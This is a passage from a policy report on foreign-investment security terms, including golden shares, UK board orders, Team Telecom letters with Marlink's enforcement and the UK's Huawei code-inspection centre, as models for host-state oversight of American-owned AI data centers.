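The vetoes may also be better at stopping a company from acting than at making it act. Under the charter, anything US Steel does without the required consent is void, so a buyer could not get good title to a plant sold without permission. But Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, asks how the government would make Nippon invest if the steel market weakened, and considers its enforcement options relatively weak. She also warns that golden shares make companies less valuable to other investors, which would raise the cost of finance if governments used them widely.

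*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, is more favourable. It argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. That flexibility could suit AI, where a rule about model size might be out of date within a year, but a veto also leaves the company dependent on whoever holds it. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) quotes a labour law professor who thinks the golden share could help the steelworkers' union but calls it a "wild card" under a president who is not firmly pro-union. The share also does not stop US Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants, one of the union's main fears about the takeover.

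### British orders that change the board

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers impose conditions on a deal through a final order. In October 2022 they allowed Sichuan Development Holding, a Chinese investor, to acquire a stake in Ligeance Aerospace Technology, the Chinese owner of the British manufacturer Gardner Aerospace. The UK government's *Publication of Notice of Final Order* (2022) removed both Chinese companies' representatives from Gardner's board and required the appointment of a government observer. It also restricted the information Gardner could share with its owners and required notice of any transfer of assets to them.

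The owners therefore lost their board seats, which they could have kept under a special security agreement, but the state gained only an observer. The public notice does not specify which papers the observer may read. Ministers revised the order in March 2024, keeping the board terms and clarifying some of the security requirements, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Ligeance Aerospace Technology Co. Ltd* (2024). A host state would want the same power to revise its terms, since security measures for an AI site could quickly become outdated.

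Another order applied to the board of a parent company, Vodafone, a British phone company that supplies many government departments. Emirates Telecommunications Group, from the United Arab Emirates, had signed an agreement that would let it influence Vodafone's policy. The UK government's *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024) set requirements for the membership of Vodafone's board and committees, and required the company to set up a National Security Committee to oversee sensitive work. Total Telecom reported that when Vodafone's British business later merged with its rival Three, ministers required a similar committee in the merged company, with a technical group under it and regular updates to the government.

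Other orders make smaller changes. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes one that required some directors of the chip design company Agile Analog to pass national security vetting. Some orders require government approval before a company appoints an operator for a facility or leases out part of it. That term would suit data centers, where hyperscalers rent chips to frontier developers. The government publishes only brief summaries of its orders, so outsiders cannot tell whether any observer or committee has changed a company's decision.

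### Decisions that never reach the local board

A host state would usually get these rights in the local subsidiary, while the American parent would decide which models to train and release. Bauerle Danzman similarly points out that Washington's golden share is in US Steel, not its parent, Nippon Steel, so it gives Washington no formal influence over Nippon's operations in other countries. This mattered little for steel, because the plants the government wanted to keep open belonged to US Steel.

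Suppose the minister in the earlier example of the 300-megawatt site also gets a security director on the local company's board. The director would see the power contracts, the guards' reports and the plans for a second building. She might learn that a large training run was coming, because the site would have to prepare for it. But the results of the model's safety tests would go to the parent's staff in the United States, and the parent's executives, not the local board, would decide whether to release the model. If she persuaded the local board to refuse the training run, the parent could move it to another country.

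A proxy board could make the problem worse. The American defense rules separate the subsidiary from its parent, on the assumption that the subsidiary holds the secrets and the parent poses the danger. (The separate board proposed for TikTok's American data unit and some of the joint ventures that run European sovereign clouds are based on similar reasoning.) A host state worried about a dangerous model needs information that the parent holds, and separation would make this harder to get. The rules also require a company with a proxy board to be able to operate as an independent business, which a data center that exists to run its parent's models could hardly do.

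Rights in the local subsidiary would still help with local risks. A government with a golden share in it could block the sale of the site to an unwanted operator, a cut in security spending or the sudden closure of a service that hospitals use.

The host state would need promises from the parent to learn about the models themselves. Foreign parents do sign such terms or become subject to them. Nippon Steel is a party to the US Steel agreement, and the British orders name the Chinese and Emirati investors. A host state could require the American parent to send its test results to the subsidiary's security committee, and refuse permission for the next building if the parent did not. The state would find it much harder to change the parent's own board. British ministers were able to change Vodafone's because Vodafone is a British company.

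### Whether appointed directors can do the job

Even on local matters, an appointed director may be a weak check. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, explains that the foreign parent nominates outside directors and the government approves them, so a parent can look for people who are unlikely to cause trouble. These directors work part-time, attend board and committee meetings every quarter, and depend on managers for most of what they know. In 1996 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already reported weaknesses in the security arrangements at foreign-owned contractors in *Defense Industrial Security*.

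The defence rules partly address this. Outside directors cannot have worked with the company or its owner before. Managers cannot replace the security officer unless the committee's chair agrees, which protects the directors' main source of information. The directors can also go to the government themselves. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn companies that an outside director is difficult to remove and may complain to officials that the owner is exercising improper control.

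These protections do more to keep directors independent of the company than to keep them informed. A director with no ties to the company can still miss a breach if nobody shows her the records, and an AI site would produce far more technical data than a part-time director could read. She would need her own engineers and direct access to the site's security logs. The agreement would also have to guard against a repeat of what happened at TuSimple, for instance by barring the company from removing a security director without the government's consent and from starting new work on the site while the seat is empty.

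## Team Telecom: security promises written into an operating licence

A company needs a licence or other permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, to provide telecom services between the United States and another country or to land an international undersea cable on American territory. When an applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC normally asks Team Telecom whether approval would create risks for national security or law enforcement. The Attorney General chairs Team Telecom, and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other standing members.

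All three departments also sit on CFIUS. CFIUS examines purchases, while Team Telecom advises on licences to operate, according to the Justice Department's guide *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*. Team Telecom's terms are easier to study because the FCC's public files contain some of its agreements, whereas CFIUS keeps its agreements confidential.

### From promise to licence condition

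The White House's *Executive Order on Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, from April 2020, gives Team Telecom 120 days for a first review. That period starts only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the officials' questions. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment. If standard terms would deal with any risk, Team Telecom can recommend them straight away. Otherwise it has 90 more days to consider special terms or a refusal.

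A company that accepts terms signs a letter or, in some cases, a more formal national security agreement. Team Telecom then tells the FCC that it has no objection to the licence as long as the company keeps its promises. The FCC makes its own decision, but if it agrees, it makes compliance a condition of the licence. A company that breaks those promises then also violates its licence, and the FCC can act against it.

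The process can be slow. Edge Cable Holdings, a Meta subsidiary, applied on 24 December 2024 for a licence for the ORCA cable. An FCC (2026) notice shows that Team Telecom was still in its first review almost 17 months later, when it extended the deadline to 30 June 2026. The notice describes the extension as granted to the applicant, so Edge may have needed some of the time itself.

### The letter for the Amitié cable

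The Amitié cable connects Lynn, Massachusetts, with Bude in Britain and Le Porge in France. In April 2021 a Microsoft unit, a Vodafone company, Edge and the cable operator Aqua Comms sent the Department of Homeland Security a letter of assurances about the cable. The letter is attached to the *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Authorization and License*, in which NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, passed Team Telecom's advice to the FCC. The petition is dated 12 April, and the FCC granted the licence the next day, according to its *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016*.

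The letter has 19 clauses. The last only explains how to count days and hours.

| Clause | What the companies promise | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security contact | To name American citizens, approved by the department, with one on call at all hours | Nominate within 30 days |
| 2. System information | To hand over network maps, maintenance contracts and repair plans | 60 days, then within 30 days of any request |
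| 3. Operations | To be able to cut traffic to and from the United States, and to get approval for the control centre's location and operator | Department decides within 45 days |
| 4. Equipment list | To list the main components, with their makers, versions and suppliers | 60 days |
| 5–7. Equipment changes | To give notice before they modify equipment, change suppliers or test a new supplier's products | 45 days before |
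| 8. Objections | To stop upgrading or servicing equipment that the department rejects | Department answers within 90 days |
| 9–10. Security | To submit policies on computer and physical access, and to escort visitors | 90 days |
| 11. Staff | To screen people who could access or who guard the American part of the system | Policy within 90 days |
| 12. Incidents | To report unauthorised access, disruption and material breaches of the letter | 48 hours, with details in 15 days if asked |
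| 13. Training | To teach staff about the letter, including their duty to report violations | 90 days, then every year |
| 14. Services | To give notice of changes to the cable's services or operations | 45 days before |
| 15. Ownership | To report any new foreign owner with more than 10 percent | 15 days |
| 16. Annual report | To list every known breach, accidental or deliberate | Each anniversary |
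| 17. Audit | To pay for an outside audit if the department asks for one | Normally once a year at most |
| 18. Visits | To give officials access to sites, records and staff | 48 hours' notice, or less in an emergency |

The clause on operations has a parallel in AI compute. The companies must be able to cut traffic from inside the United States, so a shutdown would not depend on staff or equipment abroad. Officials would need legal authority beyond the letter to order a shutdown. If they ordered one, the companies could tell the public that they had been forced to interrupt service, unless the order restricted disclosure.

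The equipment clauses cover even routine maintenance if it changes how a component works or where it is. In an emergency the companies can make the repair first and report it within ten days. Otherwise they give 45 days' notice, but the department has 90 days to answer, so they could apparently install a part and learn weeks later that officials object to it. The department's approval deadlines also pause during a government shutdown. An AI site that often replaces chips and software would have trouble with a notice rule like this unless it covered only a short list of changes.

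The audit clause is meant to keep the auditor independent even though the companies pay. The companies nominate candidates, but the department can reject them and ask about their past dealings with the companies. The department also approves the scope and method of the audit and can meet the auditor without the companies present.

The letter sets no fines. If the companies break it, Team Telecom can ask the FCC to change or revoke the licence, in addition to any other legal remedy. Either side can ask to renegotiate when circumstances change, but refusing new terms does not by itself count as bad faith.

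Google and Meta accepted further terms for another cable, Pacific Light, which was originally meant to reach Hong Kong. In June 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection. The applicants withdrew their application, and Google's and Meta's subsidiaries reapplied for a cable linking the United States only with Taiwan and the Philippines. The Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* describes the agreements they signed in December 2021. The companies must assess the risk to sensitive data every year, restrict access by the Hong Kong company that owned Pacific Light, and look for more connection points elsewhere in Asia.

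The hyperscalers Microsoft and Google have accepted detailed security terms from their own government. A host state could cite these agreements if an American company called similar terms unworkable. The company might reply that it trusts the US government with its network maps more than a foreign ministry.

### Marlink

Marlink, a Houston company with a majority owner in Luxembourg, provides satellite communications at sea and on land. The FCC first authorised its international services in 2001. Twenty years later its controlling investor, Apax Partners, needed the FCC's approval to transfer control to a new owner. After a Team Telecom review, Marlink signed a letter on 5 May 2022 promising to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before it gave any foreign employee access to certain American records, communications or infrastructure.

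On 22 May 2024 Marlink notified the Justice Department that it planned to give several foreign employees access. According to Pillsbury, the notice led officials to ask whether other foreign employees already had access. The department referred the case to the FCC in May 2025. According to the FCC's *Consent Decree*, 303 foreign employees had access, and Marlink had given it to 186 of them without first submitting them for vetting. The FCC blamed an inadequate manual screening procedure. The Justice Department later approved all 186.

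Marlink settled in January 2026. It admitted the facts and agreed to pay $175,000, about $940 for each employee it had failed to submit. It must also appoint a senior compliance officer, check every new employee against the letter's requirements, train the relevant staff every year and report any new breach within 30 days. Most of these duties last 36 months, and the company must file four progress reports in that time. In return, the FCC agreed not to use the same facts to open another case or challenge Marlink's fitness to hold licences, unless new evidence appears.

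The FCC (2026) called this the first enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (2026) mentions an earlier case, from 2024, in which affiliates of Liberty Latin America paid a penalty over Team Telecom letters and rules on reporting data breaches. Even counting that case, few enforcement actions are on record.

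The breach may have done no harm, since officials had no objection to any of the 186 employees. It is more worrying that officials learned of it through the company's own request, two years after the company signed the letter, and apparently not from the annual compliance reports the letter required. Mayer Brown advises companies to build vetting into the automated systems that grant access. A host state could require this at an AI site, so that nobody in a restricted role could get an account before the ministry had received their name.

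The payment was tiny compared with the $60 million that CFIUS obtained from T-Mobile, and the FCC's power to fine companies was in doubt. Morgan Lewis' *First of Its Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) noted that the Supreme Court was about to consider that power. Even without it, the FCC could still change or revoke a licence.

### Taking the licence away

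The FCC refused China Mobile's application in 2019. It then used its strongest remedy against Chinese carriers, revoking the authorisations of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021 and of Pacific Networks, ComNet and China Unicom's subsidiary in 2022. China Unicom's subsidiary had held its authorisation since 2002, according to RTHK's *US moves to block HK telecoms carrier* (2025).

China Unicom's subsidiary challenged the decision in court. One issue was whether the FCC, which can issue certificates to carriers under the Communications Act, can also revoke them. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, held that the power to issue a certificate implies a power to revoke it. The FCC's finding that the company lacked candour in its statements to the regulator also counted against it. Courts upheld the other revocations too. A host state could avoid this kind of dispute by writing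 the power to revoke into its licensing law.

In October 2025 the FCC cited the Hong Kong carrier HKT's affiliation with China Unicom and ordered HKT to explain why the agency should not begin proceedings to revoke its authority as well. All these companies had ties to the Chinese state, so it is unclear whether the FCC would go as far against a company from an allied country. Revocation would also be much harder to use against a company that many Americans relied on.

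Revoking a licence affects only the activities the licence covers. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on how to revoke the authority that companies on its security blacklist, the "Covered List", have under a general authorisation to provide services within the United States. It was also considering whether to stop other carriers from connecting to those companies' networks. A host state that revoked a company's licence to train models would similarly need to decide whether the company could keep serving existing models from the same building.

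### From negotiated letters to general rules

Letters bind only the companies that sign them. In August 2025, the FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) set rules on some of the subjects these letters usually cover, and the rules apply to every company licensed to land an undersea cable. This was the first major update of the FCC's undersea cable rules since 2001.

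Every licensee must now have a plan for cyber and physical security, signed by a senior officer. Existing licensees had a year to put one in place. Licensees cannot add equipment or services from the Covered List, and they are responsible if a contractor's failure compromises the security of their systems. New leases cannot let a company under a foreign adversary's control own or run the terminal equipment that connects a cable to networks on land. Applications from such companies, or for cables that would land in an adversary country, face a presumption of refusal.

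The security plan requirement is looser than the Amitié letter. Companies choose their own controls, and the FCC sees the plan only if it asks, whereas the Amitié companies had to submit their policies to Homeland Security for approval. The FCC expects Team Telecom's agreements to be at least as demanding as the new baseline, so it presumes that a company that fully carries out its agreement also meets the security plan rule.

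Companies objected to the cost and duplication. One industry group told the FCC that rules on computer access and supply chains would add a significant burden without making data much safer. The FCC replied that spies could tap cables or break into the networks that control them, so protection against physical damage was not enough. The FCC gave way on some other points. Microsoft had called it impractical for a large company's top executives to sign security plans, and the FCC agreed to accept the chief information security officer's signature. The Telecommunications Industry Association had warned that replacing equipment on the seabed would probably cost more than it was worth. The FCC let companies keep the blacklisted equipment they already had, but asked for comments on whether they should eventually have to remove it.

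In June 2026 the FCC (2026) let some applicants skip Team Telecom's review if they certify that they meet ten standards. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* lists the standards, which include stronger security controls, continued monitoring and incident reports within 72 hours. The first standard requires a fairly recent licence that came with a mitigation agreement, so a newcomer still needs the full review. From 2028, a recent licence granted through the exemption will also count. A host state could similarly offer faster approval to companies that accept published terms and have kept to them at an earlier site.

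The FCC also created a general licence for companies that own or run terminal equipment, and proposed that cable owners use contracts to make these companies follow the rules. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members include cable and data center owners, opposes this. It argues that cable owners would have to collect sensitive information from customers who may also be their competitors, and that a contract lets them audit or cut off a customer but does not ensure compliance. It also says the FCC "vastly underestimates" the costs of its proposals. INCOMPAS's members would bear those costs, but its point about competitors is strong. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warns by contrast that the general licence leaves other users of the same equipment outside strict security standards.

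Both criticisms would apply to data centers where a hyperscaler rents chips to frontier developers. If only the hyperscaler held a licence, the host state would have to leave the tenants unsupervised or ask the hyperscaler to police them, even though their models may compete with its own. The state could instead license the largest tenants directly, but it would then have more companies to supervise.

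### Why a continuing licence gives more lasting power

The safe harbor normally stops CFIUS from reopening a deal it has cleared. But Team Telecom can review an existing licence whenever a majority of its members votes to, even if the company has done nothing wrong. It can then recommend new conditions or revocation.

A licence also gives the government regular opportunities to ask for more security commitments. Marlink had held its authorisation for two decades before a change of owner led to its 2022 letter. Cable licences last 25 years, and a company renewing one has to meet the rules in force at the time. The 2025 order also applied the FCC's routine conditions to all cable licensees, whatever the date of their licence. An approval for a single purchase gives the government these opportunities only if the agreement provides for them.

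This power has limits. Team Telecom needs "credible evidence" of a risk before it recommends new conditions or revocation, the FCC can reject its advice, and courts can review the FCC's decision. The FCC also needs the State Department's approval to revoke a cable licence. Without such limits, investors might hesitate to put billions of dollars into a site whose terms could change at any time.

In the earlier example of a 300-megawatt data center, the energy minister would have much less leverage if the company never wanted a second building. Suppose the law required large AI sites to hold an operating licence, renewable every five years. If a new kind of model created a risk nobody foresaw when the site opened, the minister could add a reporting duty to the licence. The company would probably ask for protections before it agreed to build, such as a requirement that the minister show credible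 evidence of the risk and a right to appeal in court.

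## The UK's Huawei evaluation centre: inspecting a vendor's code for a decade

Team Telecom relies on companies' notices and reports, backed by audits and site visits. The UK went further with Huawei. For a decade, engineers with high-level security clearance examined the company's source code.

### A Huawei building under British direction

Huawei became prominent in the UK in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later won contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on arrangements to manage the risk to national security, and that November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

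Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it. But the centre's main duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the yearly programme of work and reviewed the staff's competence. GCHQ also helped choose the managing director. The director who retired in 2015 had spent 40 years at the agency. To replace him, GCHQ and Huawei agreed on a shortlist and interviewed the candidates together. Huawei then confirmed the chosen candidate, a security expert from Microsoft.

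Staff had to be British nationals who could pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Few people both had the necessary skills and could pass. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and gained eight recruits, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2016*. The centre employed 25 people in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that a centre inside Huawei could be independent of the company. In 2013 it recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff, or at least that the government strengthen oversight of the centre, according to the UK government's *Review by the National Security Adviser* (2013). The review found the centre independent enough and concluded that it was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. But it recommended an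 Oversight Board, which began work in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, network operators and Huawei. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

The Board published its full analysis in its annual reports, without a confidential annex, so outsiders know far more about this centre's findings than about compliance with any CFIUS agreement.

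The British government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check the centre's independence every year. The auditors looked for undue influence from Huawei over budgets, hiring, purchases, the choice of products and the reports. GCHQ reviewed the technical work separately. Most of the problems the auditors found were small. The first audit found that Huawei had been setting staff bonuses without consulting the centre's managers. In 2019 Huawei received three reports, all on low-impact issues, before the NCSC or the operators did. In December 2020 the letter that gave the managing director authority over money and staff expired, and Huawei was late to replace it. None of these lapses seems to have affected the inspections, but they show how much the centre depended on the cooperation of Huawei, its owner.

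### Why Huawei accepted inspection

Huawei probably agreed to the centre mainly to keep its access to the British market. It was selling equipment to most of the country's large operators, and the centre gave the government a way to let those sales continue. A few dozen inspectors were a small expense for a company that had 170,000 employees in 2015.

Huawei also kept control of its code. The inspectors worked on Huawei's own premises, and when the centre moved to a new building in 2018, both Huawei's headquarters and the British government checked that it was secure enough. The company also got useful work for its money. In 2014 the centre sent Huawei's developers in China more than 100 reports about the quality of their code and about practices that worried the inspectors. With Huawei's approval, the centre could test equipment for customers in other countries, and it had two such arrangements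 in 2014.

An American AI developer might accept an inspection centre for similar reasons, especially if one centre's findings satisfied several host states.

### How an inspection worked

The inspectors' methods changed over the decade, but by the late 2010s a typical year went as follows.

1. The operators, the NCSC and the centre ranked Huawei's products by how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach the equipment. The NCSC then approved a programme of work. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.
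2. The centre requested what it needed from Huawei, which had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware.
3. In a "product evaluation", inspectors tested one product by itself, mostly with automated tools. They checked how it handled faulty messages, whether it had the security settings Huawei claimed, and whether its code contained common mistakes.
4. In a "solution evaluation", they recreated part of an operator's network, where possible with the operator's real settings, and examined it as an attacker would.
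5. They reported any flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. The NCSC assessed the national risk, the operators protected their networks and Huawei worked on a repair.

If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, however, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until the British side had assessed the danger and protected its networks. This happened in 2019, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

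In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and three solution evaluations. It told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including weak encryption and default passwords, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2019*.

### Binary equivalence

Telecom equipment runs a binary, a set of machine instructions that software tools produce from source code in a process called a build. Inspecting source code is useful only if the binary in the network came from that code, and binary equivalence is proof that it did.

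Suppose inspectors review the source code of a mobile base station's login program, which admits an engineer who types the right password, and find nothing wrong. A programmer at the company then adds one line that also admits anyone who types "magnolia", and the company builds the binary from that version. Every base station in the country now has a secret way in that doesn't appear in the inspectors' copy. An accident could be almost as harmful, for instance if the company built the binary from an old copy that lacked a security fix.

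To rule this out, the inspectors can build the program from their own copy and compare the result with the binary on the equipment. The extra line would show up as a difference. But this works only if the same source code produces the same binary every time, or if the inspectors can explain any differences. Some of Huawei's tools could turn the same code into different binaries, in some cases because of settings on the machine that ran them. Two honest builds might then differ in many places, and the secret line could go unnoticed among the harmless differences.

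Even a perfect match proves only that the inspectors have the right code. The Oversight Board pointed out that a match does not make the code secure or well written.

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011. It could not, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code, and within a year it had sent everything again. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the inspectors had apparently been working from incomplete code for most of the centre's first seven years.

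### From assurance to "only limited assurance"

In 2015, 2016 and 2017, the Board told the National Security Adviser that the centre had met its duty to provide assurance. *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that any risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated".

These verdicts now look generous. In 2016 the Oversight Board had already described the code as below industry good practice, and work on binary equivalence was at an early stage. The 2017 report revealed that Huawei had sent incomplete code and could not build the same binary twice, yet the overall verdict stayed the same. The Board seems to have been judging whether the centre did its job well, not whether Huawei's equipment was safe.

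In its *Annual Report 2018*, the Board said it could now offer "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, for two main reasons. One was that Huawei still could not build its products consistently. Huawei's engineers studied four products from different parts of the company and found the same problem in all of them. After a great deal of work they could reliably rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, but operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have.

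The other reason was old software from outside suppliers. Some of it was critical to security and would lose its existing support in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep many products containing it in service for longer. British officials discovered this in September 2017, when they visited Shenzhen and reviewed how Huawei managed such software. Seven years of inspections in Banbury had apparently not revealed it.

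### What the inspectors found in 2018

The 2019 report, which covers the centre's work in 2018, contains the most detailed evidence and describes a disorderly build process. The virtual machines that Huawei used to build its software held leftovers from earlier builds and sometimes unrelated source code. Engineers had installed the same tools several times, and many were long out of date. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly.

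In June 2018 NCSC officials tested Huawei's claims during a Board meeting at the company's offices in Shanghai. Huawei first presented the process it was supposed to follow for managing components. The officials then picked one component, OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts communications, and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

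The centre also compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station. The later one was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The table shows what the inspectors found when they searched both versions for OpenSSL.

| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 different versions | 6, of 2 different versions |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 different versions | 17, of 3 different versions |
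| Fragments | From 10 different versions | From the same 10 versions |

Duplicate copies are dangerous because a programmer who fixes a flaw in one copy may miss the others. Huawei had removed most of the duplicates, but the later version still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

The inspectors then counted risky instructions in the binary for one circuit board that handled communication with outside networks. A safe function for copying data checks that the data will fit into the space set aside for it. An unsafe function skips this check, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use the safe functions.

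| What the function does | Direct uses of safe functions | Direct uses of unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copies text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formats text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

In some places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. This made the code appear to follow the rules when it did not. The Board thought some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

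The Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product. Huawei got a week's extension, then four more weeks after the NCSC and the operators rejected its first attempt, but still produced no plan they found credible. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform how it developed software. The Board called this a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. The Board had reason to doubt the promise, because Huawei had made similar ones since 2012 without any visible improvement, and had rejected the centre's findings when it reported many of the same problems in 2016.

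### Repairs without reform, 2019 and 2020

According to the next two reports, Huawei repaired specific faults when officials pressed it but did not change the way it worked. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. The Oversight Board welcomed this but noted that Huawei had done the work as a special project for the UK, so the NCSC did not expect the result to last. In the same year the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four operators, because Huawei had not given them all the same one.

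Repairs could also create new problems. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks, and British operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its repair added a command that could switch off a whole layer of the product's defences.

Replacing the outdated operating system that officials had learned of in 2017 was slow because it ran on a very large number of circuit boards across the country. Huawei took 18 months to begin. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the boards. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25 percent still to be dealt with, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

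Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the Board found "no overall improvement" that year towards the quality the NCSC expected.

### Bad engineering, not sabotage

In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed basic failures of engineering and security practice. To the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws it described in 2020 against British networks.

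This does not show that Huawei's equipment was free of deliberate weaknesses. The NCSC was commenting only on the defects the inspectors had found, and a deliberate flaw could easily pass for a mistake in code with hundreds of accidental ones. Chinese intelligence also might not need to plant a flaw, because it could exploit any ordinary programming error it discovered, as could criminals or other governments.

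### The removal decision

In January 2020, 18 months after the Board lowered its assurance, the British government still planned to let Huawei play a limited part in 5G networks. One condition was that the NCSC have a plan for managing the risks of the company's equipment, and the centre's work was part of that plan.

American sanctions disrupted this arrangement. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, restricting what American companies could sell it. A year later it extended the restrictions to some products, including chips, made in other countries with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around different components. The centre had already begun examining products Huawei had modified in response to the first restrictions, and expected to need much more effort and skill in hardware analysis to be equally confident in them.

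After the new rules, the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The sanctions may not have been the only reason for the decision. E+T's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September* reported that it also came amid diplomatic pressure from Britain's intelligence allies. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered, but the defects the inspectors found were probably not decisive. According to Telecoms Tech News, the government let operators keep Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment because it saw no security reason to remove it. That equipment included the kind of 4G base station whose software the Board had severely criticised.

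The sanctions also made it hard for the centre to get some of its testing tools and equipment, because it was part of Huawei's British business and so was on the Entity List too. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still indirectly owned. A host state that asked an American AI developer to own and run its inspection centre would face a similar risk, because the US government could restrict what the centre could buy or share.

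### Taking the equipment out

The government gave its policy legal force in 2022 by issuing a direction to 35 operators, which the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) describes. Operators had to remove Huawei from their core networks, the central systems that manage calls and data, by the end of 2023, a deadline the government had already moved back from January 2023. BT still missed it because its 2G and 3G services depended on Huawei equipment, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. BT's mobile business, EE, did meet a separate target to limit Huawei to 35 percent of its 5G access network after July 2023, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024).

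BT's boss told a conference that the Huawei ban had cost the company £500m (City A.M., *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*). Vodafone's network chief told the same conference that his company had to scale back 5G because it needed to replace Huawei's equipment at existing sites before adding 5G to them. Ministers had rejected calls for a ban by 2024, saying faster removal would increase the risk of disruption to mobile networks.

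As of December 2026, operators have about a year left to remove the rest of Huawei's 5G equipment. The centre's role has probably shrunk, since the Oversight Board expected in 2021 that operators would submit far fewer new products. The NCSC still considered the centre essential for managing the Huawei equipment already in use. Since the older mobile equipment can stay, someone may need to keep checking its software after 2027.

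### Did inspection work?

The NCSC argued that the discovery of so many defects was a sign of "the model working properly", and much supports this view. Without the centre, British operators would have run the same flawed equipment and known much less about it. Because the inspectors understood the defects, operators could protect their networks and the NCSC could tell Huawei exactly what to repair, as it did in one case in 2019. The 2018 downgrade also suggests that a centre Huawei paid for could still report bad news about Huawei.

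On the other hand, the British authorities first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools, and eight years later the company still did not do so consistently. The inspectors could find faults and help with repairs, but they could not make Huawei change how it wrote software. Their findings also did not automatically limit its sales, because the Board had no power over what operators bought. BT, Vodafone and Three all launched 5G networks with some Huawei equipment after the Board had reduced its assurance.

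Inspection also could not settle whether the UK should trust Huawei. Inspectors examine software a company has already written, so they cannot know what it would put in the next update if its government ordered it to. Simeon Gilding's team in Australia had worried about this danger. Binary equivalence would help catch a malicious update only if the inspectors could check every version before operators installed it, and five versions of one base station already strained a staff of about 40.

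The centre was therefore good at finding problems, but its main weakness was that nobody had decided in advance what would happen if Huawei did not fix them. The government could have agreed with operators in 2010 that they would buy no new Huawei product until inspectors had rebuilt its binary from the source code. That would have given Huawei a commercial reason to fix its build process years earlier. At the 300-megawatt site in the earlier example, the ministry's power to hold back the second building could serve the same purpose. Inspecting an AI model differs technically from reading code, but in both cases a company has little reason to act on results it can ignore.

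## Why Washington rejected Project Texas, and what replaced it

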